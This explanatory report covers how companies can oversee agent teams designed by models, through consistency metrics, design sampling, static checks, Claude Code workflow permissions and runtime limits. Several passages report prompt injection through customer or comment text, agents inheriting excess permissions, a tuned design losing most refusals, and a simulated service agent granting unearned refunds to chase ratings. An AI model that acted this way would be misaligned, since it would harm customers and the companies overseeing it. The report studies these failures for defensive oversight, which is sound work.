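The first task is to match the steps of two runs. A program converts each step's description into numbers that represent its meaning, then measures the similarity of every pair of steps across the runs. It discards pairs below a threshold and chooses the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. "Write to the customer" can therefore match "draft a reply". Suppose that A, B and C have matches, but F is too unlike E to match it.

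The node score measures how many steps survive in the same relative order. The matched steps come in the order A, C, B, which are steps 1, 3 and 2 of the reference. The longest run that keeps the reference order has two steps, either A and C or A and B. Two steps are 2/4 = 0.5 of the new design and 2/5 = 0.4 of the reference. The score combines these fractions with a formula that pulls the result towards the lower one:

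node score = (2 × 0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.44

The graph score measures how closely the dependencies in the two designs match, including indirect ones. Among the three matched steps, the reference has A before B, A before C, and B before C. The new design has A before B, A before C, and C before B. Two of the three dependencies in each design also appear in the other, so both fractions are 2/3 and the graph score is 0.67. This calculation follows the written explanation, which compares only matched steps. The printed formula counts all ten of the reference's dependencies, which would lower the score to 0.31.

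The scores measure how much the designs vary, but an overseer also needs to know which steps are missing. The new design in this example posts a reply without review. A design that dropped only the review would score much higher, with a node score of 0.89 and a graph score of 1.00, even though the review may be the step the company cares about most. Neither score has a separate term for permissions, so neither would show that the case resolver has access to both records and email.

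### How much the generators' designs varied

Xu and colleagues took 1,255 tasks from six benchmarks in coding, mathematics and question answering, and made five variants of each. One added requirements, one was a paraphrase, and three contained random word changes. Light noise altered 20% to 40% of the words, moderate noise 40% to 60%, and heavy noise 60% to 80%, but none of them changed the critical phrases. Including the originals, this made 7,530 requests, for which they collected 31,889 designs. They set the temperature to zero throughout.

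| Request | AFlow | Flow (coding only) | ScoreFlow | RobustFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Extra requirements | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrase | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Light noise | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Moderate noise | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Heavy noise | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

Each figure averages the node and graph scores over the benchmarks, but several don't match the detailed scores printed beside them. Flow's 0.37, the lowest in the table, should be about 0.45 by those scores.

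The paraphrase row is the most useful for the complaint company, because real customers reword things but few scramble most of their words. The row for extra requirements is harder to interpret. A customer who adds "please answer by post" has changed what the team should do, so some change in the design is right. AFlow's high score under heavy noise isn't entirely a strength either. Xu and colleagues think AFlow falls back on a generic design when it can't understand much of the request, and that this design is stable because it ignores the details.

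The first row needs more caution than the others because the researchers never say which designs they compared. The method compares the design for an original request with the design for a variant, but this condition has no variant. The researchers averaged over ten independent runs, so they may have compared repeated designs for the same wording. In that case, the 0.60 and 0.81 would show that designs change between identical requests at temperature zero, which is how Xu and colleagues read them. If the researchers instead compared each design with a fixed reference, the scores would partly measure how well a generator reproduced that reference, and RobustFlow would have an advantage because it learned from a set of reference designs.

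AFlow's 0.60 and ScoreFlow's 0.81 also mean different things for an overseer. AFlow's search took 1,394 seconds, compared with 48 seconds for ScoreFlow, but a company needs to run it only once for each kind of task. If the company then freezes the design, the team's structure doesn't vary, and the low score matters only if the company searches again. ScoreFlow designs a new team for each request, so its variation reaches customers every day.

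RobustFlow shows that training can reduce this variation. For each task, the generator writes several candidate designs for all six wordings. A program picks the candidate that performs best, with a small bonus for designs that appear often, and training then makes the generator more likely to produce that design whichever wording it is given. This led to some loss of quality, since RobustFlow's task score of 87.79 was 6.92 points below that of FlowReasoner, the best generator tested.

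A smaller test on the coding benchmark MBPP suggests why. The researchers started from the same partly trained generator and finished the training in two ways. When they rewarded only the performance of the designs, 86.8% of the resulting programs passed and the node score was 0.49. When they also rewarded agreement between wordings, the pass rate fell to 81.9% and the node score rose to 0.88. A company that picks its generator by benchmark results alone may therefore get less stable designs. These tests used Qwen3-32B to write designs and GPT-4o-mini to carry them out. Both are well behind current models, so the direction of the trade-off is more likely to hold for newer models than its size.

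### Repeating the actions and the result

Similar questions arise about a fixed design. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web research and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles simulated customers' requests for refunds and booking changes. They tested single agents, but their formulas apply equally well to a team's runs.

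The formula for results uses the share of runs that succeed, p:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in 4 of 5 runs has p = 0.8, so its score is 0.6² = 0.36. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 5 scores only 0.04. One that succeeds in all five scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because the outcome is the same every time. The agent's overall score is the average over tasks, so an overall score of 0.85 could come from an agent that had one run differ from the other four on about a quarter of its tasks and had no variation on the rest. An earlier version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave 0 to any mixed result, so scores from that version are too low.

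Two formulas cover the actions. The first compares the mix, meaning how often each type of action occurs, and the second compares the order:

mix consistency = 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of runs

order consistency = 1 − average of (edit distance ÷ length of the longer run)

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference between two sets of proportions. It is 0 when two runs use each type of action in the same proportions and 1 when they have no type in common. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list of actions into another. For example, the complaint team might look up, draft, check and send on one run, then look up, check, draft and send on the next. The mix of actions is identical, so its divergence is 0 and its similarity score is 1. Turning one order into the other takes two replacements in a list of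 four, so the similarity score for order is 0.5.

The last formula covers resources such as time and money. For each resource, it divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean, and averages these ratios:

resource consistency = exp(−average ratio)

A score of 0.74 therefore corresponds to costs that typically vary by about 30% around their mean.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives current figures for the 15 models.

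| What repeats | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Resources | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The agents chose similar types of action from run to run, but the order varied more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Over two years of new releases, accuracy improved greatly but overall reliability improved only slightly. The newest models tested date from spring 2026, so later ones may do better. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the supplier allowed it, so a company using ordinary settings could see more variation.

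Rewording also lowered accuracy here, to between 76% and 96% of accuracy on the original requests. For all 15 models, it hurt performance more than the tool failures that the researchers introduced on purpose.

An agent can be consistent and still perform badly. The least accurate agent in the tracker completed 16.7% of its tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 was higher than that of ten others because it failed so regularly. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) makes the same point in general terms. Regular failure does help an overseer, who can find out which complaints the team gets wrong and send those to a person.

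Variation can build up from one agent to the next in a team. If each of three agents acts in its usual way in nine runs out of ten, independently of the others, all three do so together in only about seven runs out of ten. But a later agent can correct an earlier one's mistake, so the team's result may vary less than the agents' actions.

### Whether structure matters when the results are stable

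A manager might reasonably ask why it matters that a team's design changes between runs if every customer gets the right amount of money. Rabanser and colleagues partly accept this objection, noting that variety is useful in a brainstorming tool and that an agent with several ways of working may cope better with obstacles. They let users leave the consistency of actions out of the overall score.

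Some variation seems harmless. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the tools that agents called and their order scored 0.87 between runs, but the details passed to those tools, such as search terms and dates, scored only 0.69. Agents whose details varied more were not significantly more likely to fail. However, many of the differences in these tasks were as slight as writing "Alice" or "alice" in a search, whereas at the complaint company the amount of a refund could vary.

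Variation in which tools were used, and in what order, was a worse sign. Combinations of model and task with stable tool sequences succeeded in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% for less stable ones. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found a similar pattern in 8,000 runs with four models, which averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences per question. But hard questions cause both inconsistent actions and wrong answers. Among easy questions, Gemini 3 Pro still did 16.5 points better where its actions were consistent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed practically no difference. Unstable actions are therefore a reason for an overseer to look more closely, but not proof that something is wrong.

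Agents that always succeed while doing materially different things are harder to find. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) looked for them among clinical agents that place orders for patients. Agents sometimes left out an order, sent it to the wrong place or changed its contents while the overall benchmark score stayed steady. But no agent passed all five runs of a case while changing what it ordered. In the two cases where an agent passed every run and its orders still differed, only the label on the order changed. The study concludes that its agents failed inconsistently, and that stronger models would be needed to show agents succeeding consistently in materially different ways.

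The better reason to watch the structure is that a test of results can't detect every breach. τ-bench compares the final state of its database with the correct one, so an agent that opened another customer's file would still pass. If the complaint company's case resolver had access to both records and email, it could send a thousand correct letters and each would carry the same risk of a leak. Variation in permissions and approvals therefore matters however good the results are. Whether the generator uses two drafters or three matters much less, although Rabanser and colleagues note that changing action sequences make compliance audits harder.

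When a result has to be the same every time, people can keep the part that produces it fixed. Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026), in *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, ran one analysis of light from a semiconductor four times on each of four platforms. Three were commercial models that wrote their own analysis code, and they either changed their methods and numbers between runs or failed to produce a valid result. On the fourth platform, the model could only call a program containing the scientist's own procedure, and all four results were identical. Four runs are few, but a fixed procedure should give the same result from the same inputs. The complaint company could likewise give every team the same refund calculator. The refund would then stay the same even if the team changed from one complaint to the next, provided that the agents entered the same charge and dates.

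### Predicting designs by testing the generator

Judging by results from Rabanser and colleagues, an agent's confidence is a poor guide to which complaints will go wrong. They had each agent rate its confidence after finishing a task, then calculated how often a successful task received a higher rating than a failed one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the 15 models scored between 0.54 and 0.75. The researchers call this "predictability", though it measures how well the agent judges its own work, not how well an overseer can foresee the outcome.

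Sampling the generator works better, because the generator exists before any complaint arrives and doesn't change between complaints. The engineers first fix its model version, its instructions and the permissions it can grant. They then draw past complaints at random and have the generator write a design for each, without running any of the designs. A program checks every design against written rules, which might require that no agent has access to both customer records and email, or that every reply goes through a reviewer.

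Suppose the engineers check 300 designs and find no breach. If the true breach rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which is about 0.05 when r is 1%. A higher rate would make it even less likely, so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 1%. In general, n designs without a breach bound the rate at roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 designs. A single breach among the 300 would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

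This is weaker than it may sound to a manager. A test of 300 designs that finds no broken rules can't exclude a violation rate of 1%, which at 10,000 complaints a month would mean 100 teams a month that break a rule.

The bound also holds only for the mix of complaints in the sample. If 2% of complaints concern a billing error that runs through a year of statements, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. If all six designs are clean, the upper bound on the breach rate for those complaints is still 39%, which is too high to be useful. Since these complaints are the most likely to produce an unusual team, the engineers should sample them separately. Sampling 300 different complaints is also better than having the generator write 300 designs for one, because the sample then includes the different ways customers word their complaints. Even then, the bound doesn't apply to attackers,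 because their complaints aren't random draws from past ones. An attacker can keep trying different wordings until one makes the generator grant too much.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard document for banks in which every claim about an agent's reliability applies only to one exact configuration. The configuration includes the model version, tools and access rights. For a team, it also includes how the agents connect and which may delegate to which. A model update or a new tool can void the claim. Read literally, this rule would require a new document each time a generator rewires the team for a complaint.

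Hsu and colleagues consider a similar case, the internal platforms on which bank staff keep building and changing agents. They propose that a bank make one claim about the whole platform, that no agent built on it can exceed a stated ceiling, and enforce that ceiling with software. A single counterexample would disprove the claim. The complaint company could make the same kind of claim about its generator, but it would also need software that prevents breaches. Sampling can find a breach or show that breaches are rare, but no number of clean samples can prove that they never happen.

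When an orchestrator or the agents themselves build the team during the work, the engineers have to run each complaint from start to finish, with invented customers and an email tool that sends nothing, and check which team formed. The calculation is the same, but 300 full runs cost far more than 300 designs.

The overseer of a fixed team can predict most of its structure without statistics. In the team of three, for example, records and email stay separate for every complaint, including one from an attacker.

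That leaves testing behaviour, for which software engineers have a standard method called regression testing. They keep a set of old cases with known correct outcomes and rerun it after every change to see whether anything that used to work has broken. With agents, they have to run each case several times, because a team that resolves a complaint correctly 80% of the time will usually pass a single run but will pass five in a row only about a third of the time.

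Comparing tool calls is a more useful test than comparing the text of replies. In Yagubyan's runs, fewer than 5% of final replies matched word for word, even where the agents had called the same tools in the same order, so a test that compares text would fail constantly for no good reason. Comparing tool calls can also start early, because 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps. With a fixed team, an engineer can save a good run and check later runs against it. This doesn't work for a generated team, because a new design may properly need different tool calls. Its tests can check only whether the team kept the rules and got the right result. If the company generated a design once and then froze it, however, engineers can test it just like one that a person wrote.

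After a model update, engineers with a fixed team rerun their old cases, and those with a generator must also sample its designs again. If the supplier doesn't announce updates, neither group knows when to run these checks, so both need a schedule. Engineers with a generator could have it produce a new batch of designs each week from the same 300 complaints, then compare the batches by how many agents the teams had, which permissions the agents received and how many designs broke a rule.

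## Reviewing a team design written by a model before it runs

Sampling shows the engineers how often a generator breaks their rules, but not whether the design it has just written for one customer is good, so that design needs its own check. The engineers can check it because it is complete before any agent starts work and is usually a program that a person can read.

### How a generator comes to write a program

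Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, made an early case for writing designs as code. A program can express any prompt, any use of tools and any order of work, so a model that writes programs can in principle produce any team. Their method starts from an archive of designs by people, such as a debate between several models. The generator also gets a framework of under 100 lines for calling models and formatting prompts, and only has to write one function that takes a question and returns an answer. The search then repeats four steps:

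1. The generator reads the archive, describes a new design in words, writes the program for it, and goes over it twice to check that the idea is new.
2. The program runs on practice questions. If it crashes, the generator gets up to five attempts to repair it.
3. The quality of the answers gives the design a score.
4. The program and its score go into the archive, and the generator starts again.

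GPT-4 wrote the designs and GPT-3.5 ran them. After 30 rounds, GPT-4's best design for school mathematics answered 53.4% of test questions correctly, compared with 39.0% for the best human design. In reading comprehension, GPT-4's best design scored 79.4 out of 100 and the best human design scored 65.8. The gains in science and general knowledge were only three to four points.

A reviewer has to read the winning program's code, because its name may be misleading. Two of the three best mathematics designs had "Multimodal" in their names, which normally means a system handles images or sound, but the questions were plain text. The search also scored designs only on their answers, so a design's score did not depend on whether a person could follow the program.

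*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) reports that the generator did worse when it read the full archive, which was meant to let it build on its own discoveries. The paper compares three versions of the loop on four benchmarks. When the generator read every earlier design, its programs averaged 52.2% on test questions. They averaged 55.9% when it read only the seven starting designs, and so none of its own discoveries, and 55.2% when it read the seven best designs so far. The best starting designs averaged 49.0%. With only three runs of each version, the small gap between 55.9% and 55.2% means little.

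El and colleagues also calculated when a search pays for itself. Suppose the search costs C, each question then costs c to answer, and a share p of the answers are right. For n questions:

cost per right answer = (C + n·c) / (n·p)

They counted no search cost for a design by people, so its cost per right answer is just c/p. For a generated design, the search cost per answer falls toward zero as n grows. But if the generated design has a higher c/p than the human one, it stays more expensive however many questions it answers. On two benchmarks, the generated design became cheaper after about 15,000 questions, and only in the version that did not use its own discoveries. On the other two, it never did. At 10,000 complaints a month, the complaint company would reach 15,000 in six weeks, but the calculation leaves out the wages of whoever reviews the design.

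Hu and colleagues expect automated design to improve auditability because it produces "explicit, interpretable workflows", but El and colleagues warn that such systems are "difficult to audit or control prior to deployment" inside automated design loops. Neither group tested its claim, and the claims partly concern different stages. An engineer can read the program that the search selects, but every candidate must run to be scored, and in an automated loop it runs before anyone has read it. Hu and colleagues ran their candidates in isolated containers and inspected them by hand, so they didn't rely on readable code alone.

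### Approving a script in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has made teams designed by a model available to ordinary users. Since late May 2026, its model, Claude, has been able to write JavaScript workflow scripts called "dynamic workflows".

A short sample script in Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* looks for security holes in a website's code. The script starts one agent to list the files in a folder, then starts one for each file to look for missing login checks, and finally collects the findings.

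Even this script doesn't fix the size of the team, because the number of files depends on the first agent's answer. On every run, Claude Code enforces limits of 1,000 agents in total and, by default, 16 at a time. A separate setting guides Claude toward a smaller team, usually fewer than ten agents, but Anthropic describes it as advice that a prompt can override.

Before a run, Claude Code can show the user a list of planned phases. The user can start the run, cancel it, add a comment or open the script. Claude writes the phase titles, so a phase titled "Review" may not contain a reviewer. The user can check this only by reading the script, but can start the run without opening it.

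Whether the prompt appears at all depends on the permission mode, a setting for what Claude Code may do without asking.

| Permission mode | When the user sees the prompt | What decides when there is no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, or accepting file edits | Every run, with an option to stop asking about a named workflow, such as a saved one | The user's earlier choice for that workflow |
| Auto | First launch only, or never if the "ultracode" setting is on | The user's first consent, or the choice of ultracode |
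| Bypass permissions | Never | The choice of this mode; the run starts at once |
| None on screen, because another program started Claude Code | Never | Permission rules, an automatic check, or the program that started it |

When the ultracode setting is on, Claude plans a workflow for every substantial task. Typing "ultracode" in a prompt requests a single workflow. Before version 2.1.210, the word also triggered a workflow when it appeared in a relayed message, such as a comment on a proposed code change, so an outsider's text could start a team.

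Auto mode matters most in practice. It is the standard starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, and Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* recommends it for workflows. A user who approves one script in auto mode may never see a prompt for a later script, even if that script sets up a very different team.

In auto mode a second model, the classifier, reviews the agents' riskier actions in place of the user. It doesn't treat the prompts in a script as requests from the user, so those prompts can't authorize an action. The classifier makes mistakes, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier also reviews actions rather than team designs, so if the complaint company relied on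 it, an email that skipped the reviewer might get the same verdict as one the reviewer had approved.

Reading the script isn't enough to learn the agents' permissions either, because these depend on the user's settings. According to the documentation in June 2026, workflow agents always ran in the mode that accepts file edits and asks about most other commands. The security company PromptArmor reported in *Claude Dynamic Workflows use Incorrect Permissions* that the agents instead took on the session's mode, including the one that bypasses permissions. A user who had read both the script and the documentation could therefore have approved agents with far more freedom than intended. The current documentation no longer includes the claim and refers users to the general rules for subagents.

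Claude Code saves the script of every run to a file, whether or not anyone read it first. A user can open the file later or compare it line by line with the script of an earlier run. If today's script for a disputed charge differs from an approved one in three lines, the engineer at the complaint company can start with those three. The comparison is less helpful when Claude has reworded every prompt, because each change of wording counts as a difference even if the structural scores are the same.

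A user can also save a good script as a command. Later runs follow the same script with new input, such as a different list of complaint numbers. The generated team has become a fixed team, so the company can review it once, as thoroughly as it likes.

A saved team design stays fixed only if nobody changes the script file. A script saved in a project reaches everyone who copies the project, and a user's choice not to be asked again applies to the workflow's name in that project. The company therefore needs to control who can edit the script saved under that name. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) suggests telling Claude to treat a shared script as a template when users want more flexibility. A company that wants exactly the team it approved should have Claude run the script unchanged.

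A workflow can't pause for a manager's decision. Anthropic advises users who need sign-off between stages to run each stage as a separate workflow. If the complaint company wanted a person to approve large refunds, it would need one script that ends with a draft and another that sends the reply.

### What a program can check without running the design

A person needs several minutes to read a script properly, but a program can check one in a fraction of a second. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that converts designs from four common agent frameworks into graphs of steps and connections, then runs six checks. Five find structural faults, such as a step that leads nowhere, a loop with no way out, or a tool step that doesn't name its tool. The sixth checks that the design has a human approval step.

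A stricter version of the sixth check is more useful to an overseer because it tests whether every route to a sensitive tool passes through a person. The program deletes the human steps from the graph and searches forward from the start. If the search still reaches the tool, some run could get there without going through a person.

The same search works for a reviewer agent. Suppose the generator at the complaint company writes a design for the customer with a year of faulty statements. A reader lists the statements, and a separate checker compares each one with the ledger. A drafter writes the reply, and a reviewer either passes it to a sender or returns it to the drafter. For refunds under £20, though, the script passes the draft straight to the sender.

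A list of phases might not reveal the shortcut, and a check that only looked for a reviewer somewhere in the design would miss it. Searching the design with the reviewer deleted exposes it, because the search can still reach the checkers, the drafter and the sender from the reader. The engineers can then remove the shortcut before the team handles any complaint.

Other checks are simpler, though each leaves something open.

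| What the engineers check | What the design can settle | What stays open until the run |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | Whether any agent can both open records and send email | What each agent does with the access it has |
| Models | Which model each agent should use | How well that model does the job this time |
| Approval | Whether any route to the sender avoids the reviewer | Whether the reviewer notices a wrong amount |
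| Loops | Whether redrafting has a maximum number of rounds | How many rounds this reply needs |
| Size | The most checkers that the script can start | How many statements the reader lists |
| Who receives what | Whether the sender gets the statements or only the draft | Which private details the drafter put in the draft |
| Agents started later | Whether any agent has a tool for starting others | Who those agents are and what they do |

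The first row works only if the design includes the permissions. For a Claude Code script, the engineers would also have to check the user's settings.

The loop between drafter and reviewer needs a written maximum number of rounds. It passes Agentproof's wiring checks because it has an exit, but the team could repeat it many times if the reviewer never approved.

The case resolver had access to both records and email, so it would have failed the first check in the table if anyone had written that rule. A good way to find such rules is for the engineers to go through the old fixed team's design and list everything it guaranteed.

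Rules can also contain mistakes. One of Xavier and colleagues' sample rules requires approval for a new software release to come after the release. Read literally, it would pass a team that released the software before getting approval. A similar rule at the complaint company could let a reply go out before its review.

In one of the four frameworks, Agentproof identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it classifies human steps with other names as agents. It would presumably also classify an agent named "human_reviewer" as a person. This is a serious weakness when a model chooses the names. Xavier and colleagues suggest that developers could mark human steps explicitly instead.

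The evidence for the tool is limited. The researchers wrote the 18 test designs themselves and deliberately included faults. Five designs had faulty wiring and ten had no human approval step, though some of those tasks arguably didn't need one. The test shows the tool can find the faults it was built to find, but not how often real generators produce them. Nobody has yet tried to write a harmful design that gets past all six checks.

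*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026) points out that a design is easiest to check when a generator writes it once for reuse, because engineers can finish checking it before deployment. If agents can join during the run, the program has to repeat its checks each time one joins.

### Prose plans, graphs and free code

The format of a design affects how much of it a program can check. A plan in ordinary prose is the easiest for a manager to read but the hardest for a program to test. Claude Code's plan mode produces this kind of plan. Claude explores the project and writes the plan, and normally can't edit the project's files until the user approves it. The user can edit the plan, ask for changes, or approve it with or without a manual check of each later edit. After approval, Claude still decides each step of the work. At the complaint company, a plan might include "have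 someone review the reply" without specifying which agent reviews it or whether the reply can be sent without a review.

A workflow script sets the order of steps in code. Unrestricted code is hard to review because no program can work out in general what every other program will do. For example, a Python script can assemble a tool's name while it runs, so searching the script's text won't find it. Claude Code's scripts are easier to check because they can't open files, run commands or load other code. Anything that affects the outside world has to go through an agent. However, the agents' prompts can contain text from earlier agents, which a reviewer can't read in advance.

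Designs written in a restricted graph language are easier to check than designs written in code, though the language is less flexible. In *MermaidFlow* (2025), the generator writes its design in Mermaid, a simple language for flowcharts. Each node has a type, such as one for writing code or one for combining several answers, and the type determines what the node can receive and pass on. If a checker finds connections that don't fit, the generator has to try again.

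More than 90% of MermaidFlow's designs became working Python programs, compared with about 50% for AFlow, which edits Python directly. The restriction didn't lower quality on the four mathematics and coding benchmarks, where MermaidFlow averaged 80.75% and AFlow 78.67%. Both used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. A stronger model might write valid Python more often, which would reduce MermaidFlow's advantage in producing working programs.

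The word "safety" in *MermaidFlow*'s full title refers to well-formed graphs. None of MermaidFlow's node types sets an agent's permissions, and the language excludes loops, so a reviewer couldn't send a reply back to the drafter. After a graph passes the checks, a model translates it into the Python program that runs, and could leave out a connection that a person had approved. The complaint company could avoid this risk by having an ordinary program run the graph directly.

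People can also draw the process themselves and leave only its implementation to a model. Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Generalist LLMs*, tried this at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia with BPMN, a standard notation for business processes. Their system turned ten process diagrams into agents through a fixed series of steps. Two general coding agents, Roo and Cline, received the same diagrams with no restrictions on how to write the code.

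Agents from the bank's system used the right tools about 9 to 20 percentage points more often. Their scores also varied 27% less than Cline's and 40% less than Roo's across repeated attempts at the same diagram. But the system failed to produce a working agent in 14.5% of attempts, the same rate as Cline. Borman and colleagues drew the diagrams themselves and included only processes in which the inputs determine every step, which suits their method. Handling complaints about late parcels might be such a process, but handling unusual billing errors probably wouldn't be.

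Even when people draw the process themselves, part of the design can turn back into prose. The last step of the bank's method writes the diagram's logic into a prompt for an agent that plans its own tool calls. A manager can easily approve the diagram, but the agent may still not follow it.

### How carefully people read what they approve

People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, which usually concern a single command. An earlier figure from Anthropic was 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

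A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. They also had little to lose in the test environment, and people may take more care with their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode when it published these results.

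Users do seem to give plans more thought. They rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. But a user may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem or looks like too much work, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous plans people catch. None of these numbers measures how well people review a team design. A script is longer than a command and appears less often, so people may read it more closely, but a fault like the small-refund shortcut is much harder to spot than a command that deletes everything.

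This evidence helps with the disagreement between Hu and colleagues and El and colleagues. Code does make a design easier to audit if the company generates it once, because engineers can check the script with a program, read it closely and save it. If the generator writes a new design for each of 10,000 complaints a month, a reviewer faces about 480 scripts every working day. Spending one minute on each would take eight hours, and a minute isn't long enough to find a missing review. At that volume, El and colleagues' warning is closer to the truth, at least where people do the auditing.

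The complaint company can have a program check all 10,000 designs and send a reviewer only those that break a rule. If 1% break a rule, she has about five to read each working day. The program should block these designs until someone corrects them. If it only asked her to confirm each one, the company would again rely on the kind of prompt that most of the testers clicked through.

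## Running model-written designs within limits

Checks made before a run cover which agents a design contains and how they connect. A design that passes them can still do harm through what its agents do once they are running, and sometimes through agents that join later. A company therefore also needs limits that apply during the run, whatever the design contains.

### What can go wrong during a run

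| What goes wrong | How it might happen at the complaint company | The sign |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive code written by mistake | A clean-up step deletes saved statements along with temporary files | Files or records change that the task gave no reason to touch |
| Inherited permissions | A drafter starts with the orchestrator's access to email | An agent holds a tool that its part of the work doesn't need |
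| Agents starting agents without bound | Each agent on a disputed charge starts ten helpers | The number of agents and the bill rise, but finished work doesn't |
| Outside text steering the generator | A complaint contains text that reads like an instruction from the company | The design has an agent, tool or recipient that the company's own instructions don't explain |
| A design tuned for its score | The design that closes the most complaints has dropped an identity check | The score rises while results on a separate safety test fall |

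The mistakes in the first row can happen without an attacker. Hu and colleagues warned that their generator could write destructive code because of the model's limited ability or alignment, though they thought it highly unlikely to write openly malicious code.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured something similar in agents that write their own tools. They gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks, in which an agent could write a tool for a harmless first task and reuse it in a second task where security mattered. On average, the agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. In about half of those cases the tool itself had a flaw, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool but left out a check the situation required. The researchers built each pair around a known type of weakness, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

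Permissions spread because agents usually inherit them by default. In Claude Code, a subagent gets most of the main conversation's tools unless someone writes a shorter list for it, according to Anthropic's documentation. It also inherits the permission mode. If the main conversation is in one of the three more permissive modes, Claude Code ignores any stricter mode set for the subagent. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, found more generally that current frameworks can let new agents inherit too much access and can give the wrong agents the authority to stop others.

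A team can grow out of control when each new agent can start several more. If an orchestrator starts ten agents, each of those starts ten, and each of those starts ten more, the team has 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 agents. At ten pence an agent, the company would spend £111 handling a complaint that might involve £40.

The complaint company can't keep outside text away from its generator, because the generator has to read the customer's complaint. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes authority as passing from a person to the company that runs the agents, then to an orchestrator, its subagents and finally their tools. A customer's complaint has no authority over the team's design, but the generator reads it alongside its real instructions and may act on it as though the company had written it.

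### Safety lost while tuning for a score

Shao and colleagues tested the last row of the table with AFlow, which searches for one good design and reuses it. The search began with a one-step design in which a model writes an answer. Over 20 rounds, AFlow improved the design's score on ordinary programming problems. The researchers then sent requests for harmful code to the original design and the best one. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

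The winning design had a model write three answers independently and then choose among them. An engineer who read this design beforehand would have had little reason to reject it. The choosing step tended to favour the more detailed answer, which often helps with a programming problem but makes the result worse when the request is harmful. Instructing the model to consider safety when choosing brought the refusal rate back up only to 13.1%.

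This result comes from one search with one older model, Qwen2.5-72B, which refused barely a third of the harmful requests before the search. Refusals might fall less in a model that refuses more reliably. The drop is still believable, because the score did not reward refusals.

A design that picks the best of three replies by expected customer satisfaction could drift the same way, towards whichever reply offers the most money. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that kept a memory of past cases and their ratings. It behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. Its safety had collapsed by round 60. The researchers tracked this with only ten test requests, but the scenario is worryingly similar to the complaint company's business.

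The company can watch for this by keeping a set of complaints where the right answer is no, such as a request for a refund that isn't owed or for someone else's file. Engineers would test every newly tuned design on this set and wouldn't let the generator use it for tuning.

### Generators under pressure

A generator can also try to raise its score directly. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) gave coding agents 12 or 24 hours to build another agent that would do well on a hidden test. The benchmark covers five fields, including competition mathematics and software repair. Each generator worked in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files, and had a fixed budget of model calls. A second container held the answers, ran each version the generator submitted, and returned a score on practice questions.

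Only 5 of the 39 combinations of generator and field beat the average score of the best human-built agent, two of them by about a percentage point or less. Scores also varied widely between runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, a third of the combinations had a standard deviation above 0.1 over three runs, while no human-built agent exceeded 0.053. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 built an agent for science questions, the three runs scored 0.565, 0.585 and 0. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since, so the success rate is probably out of date.

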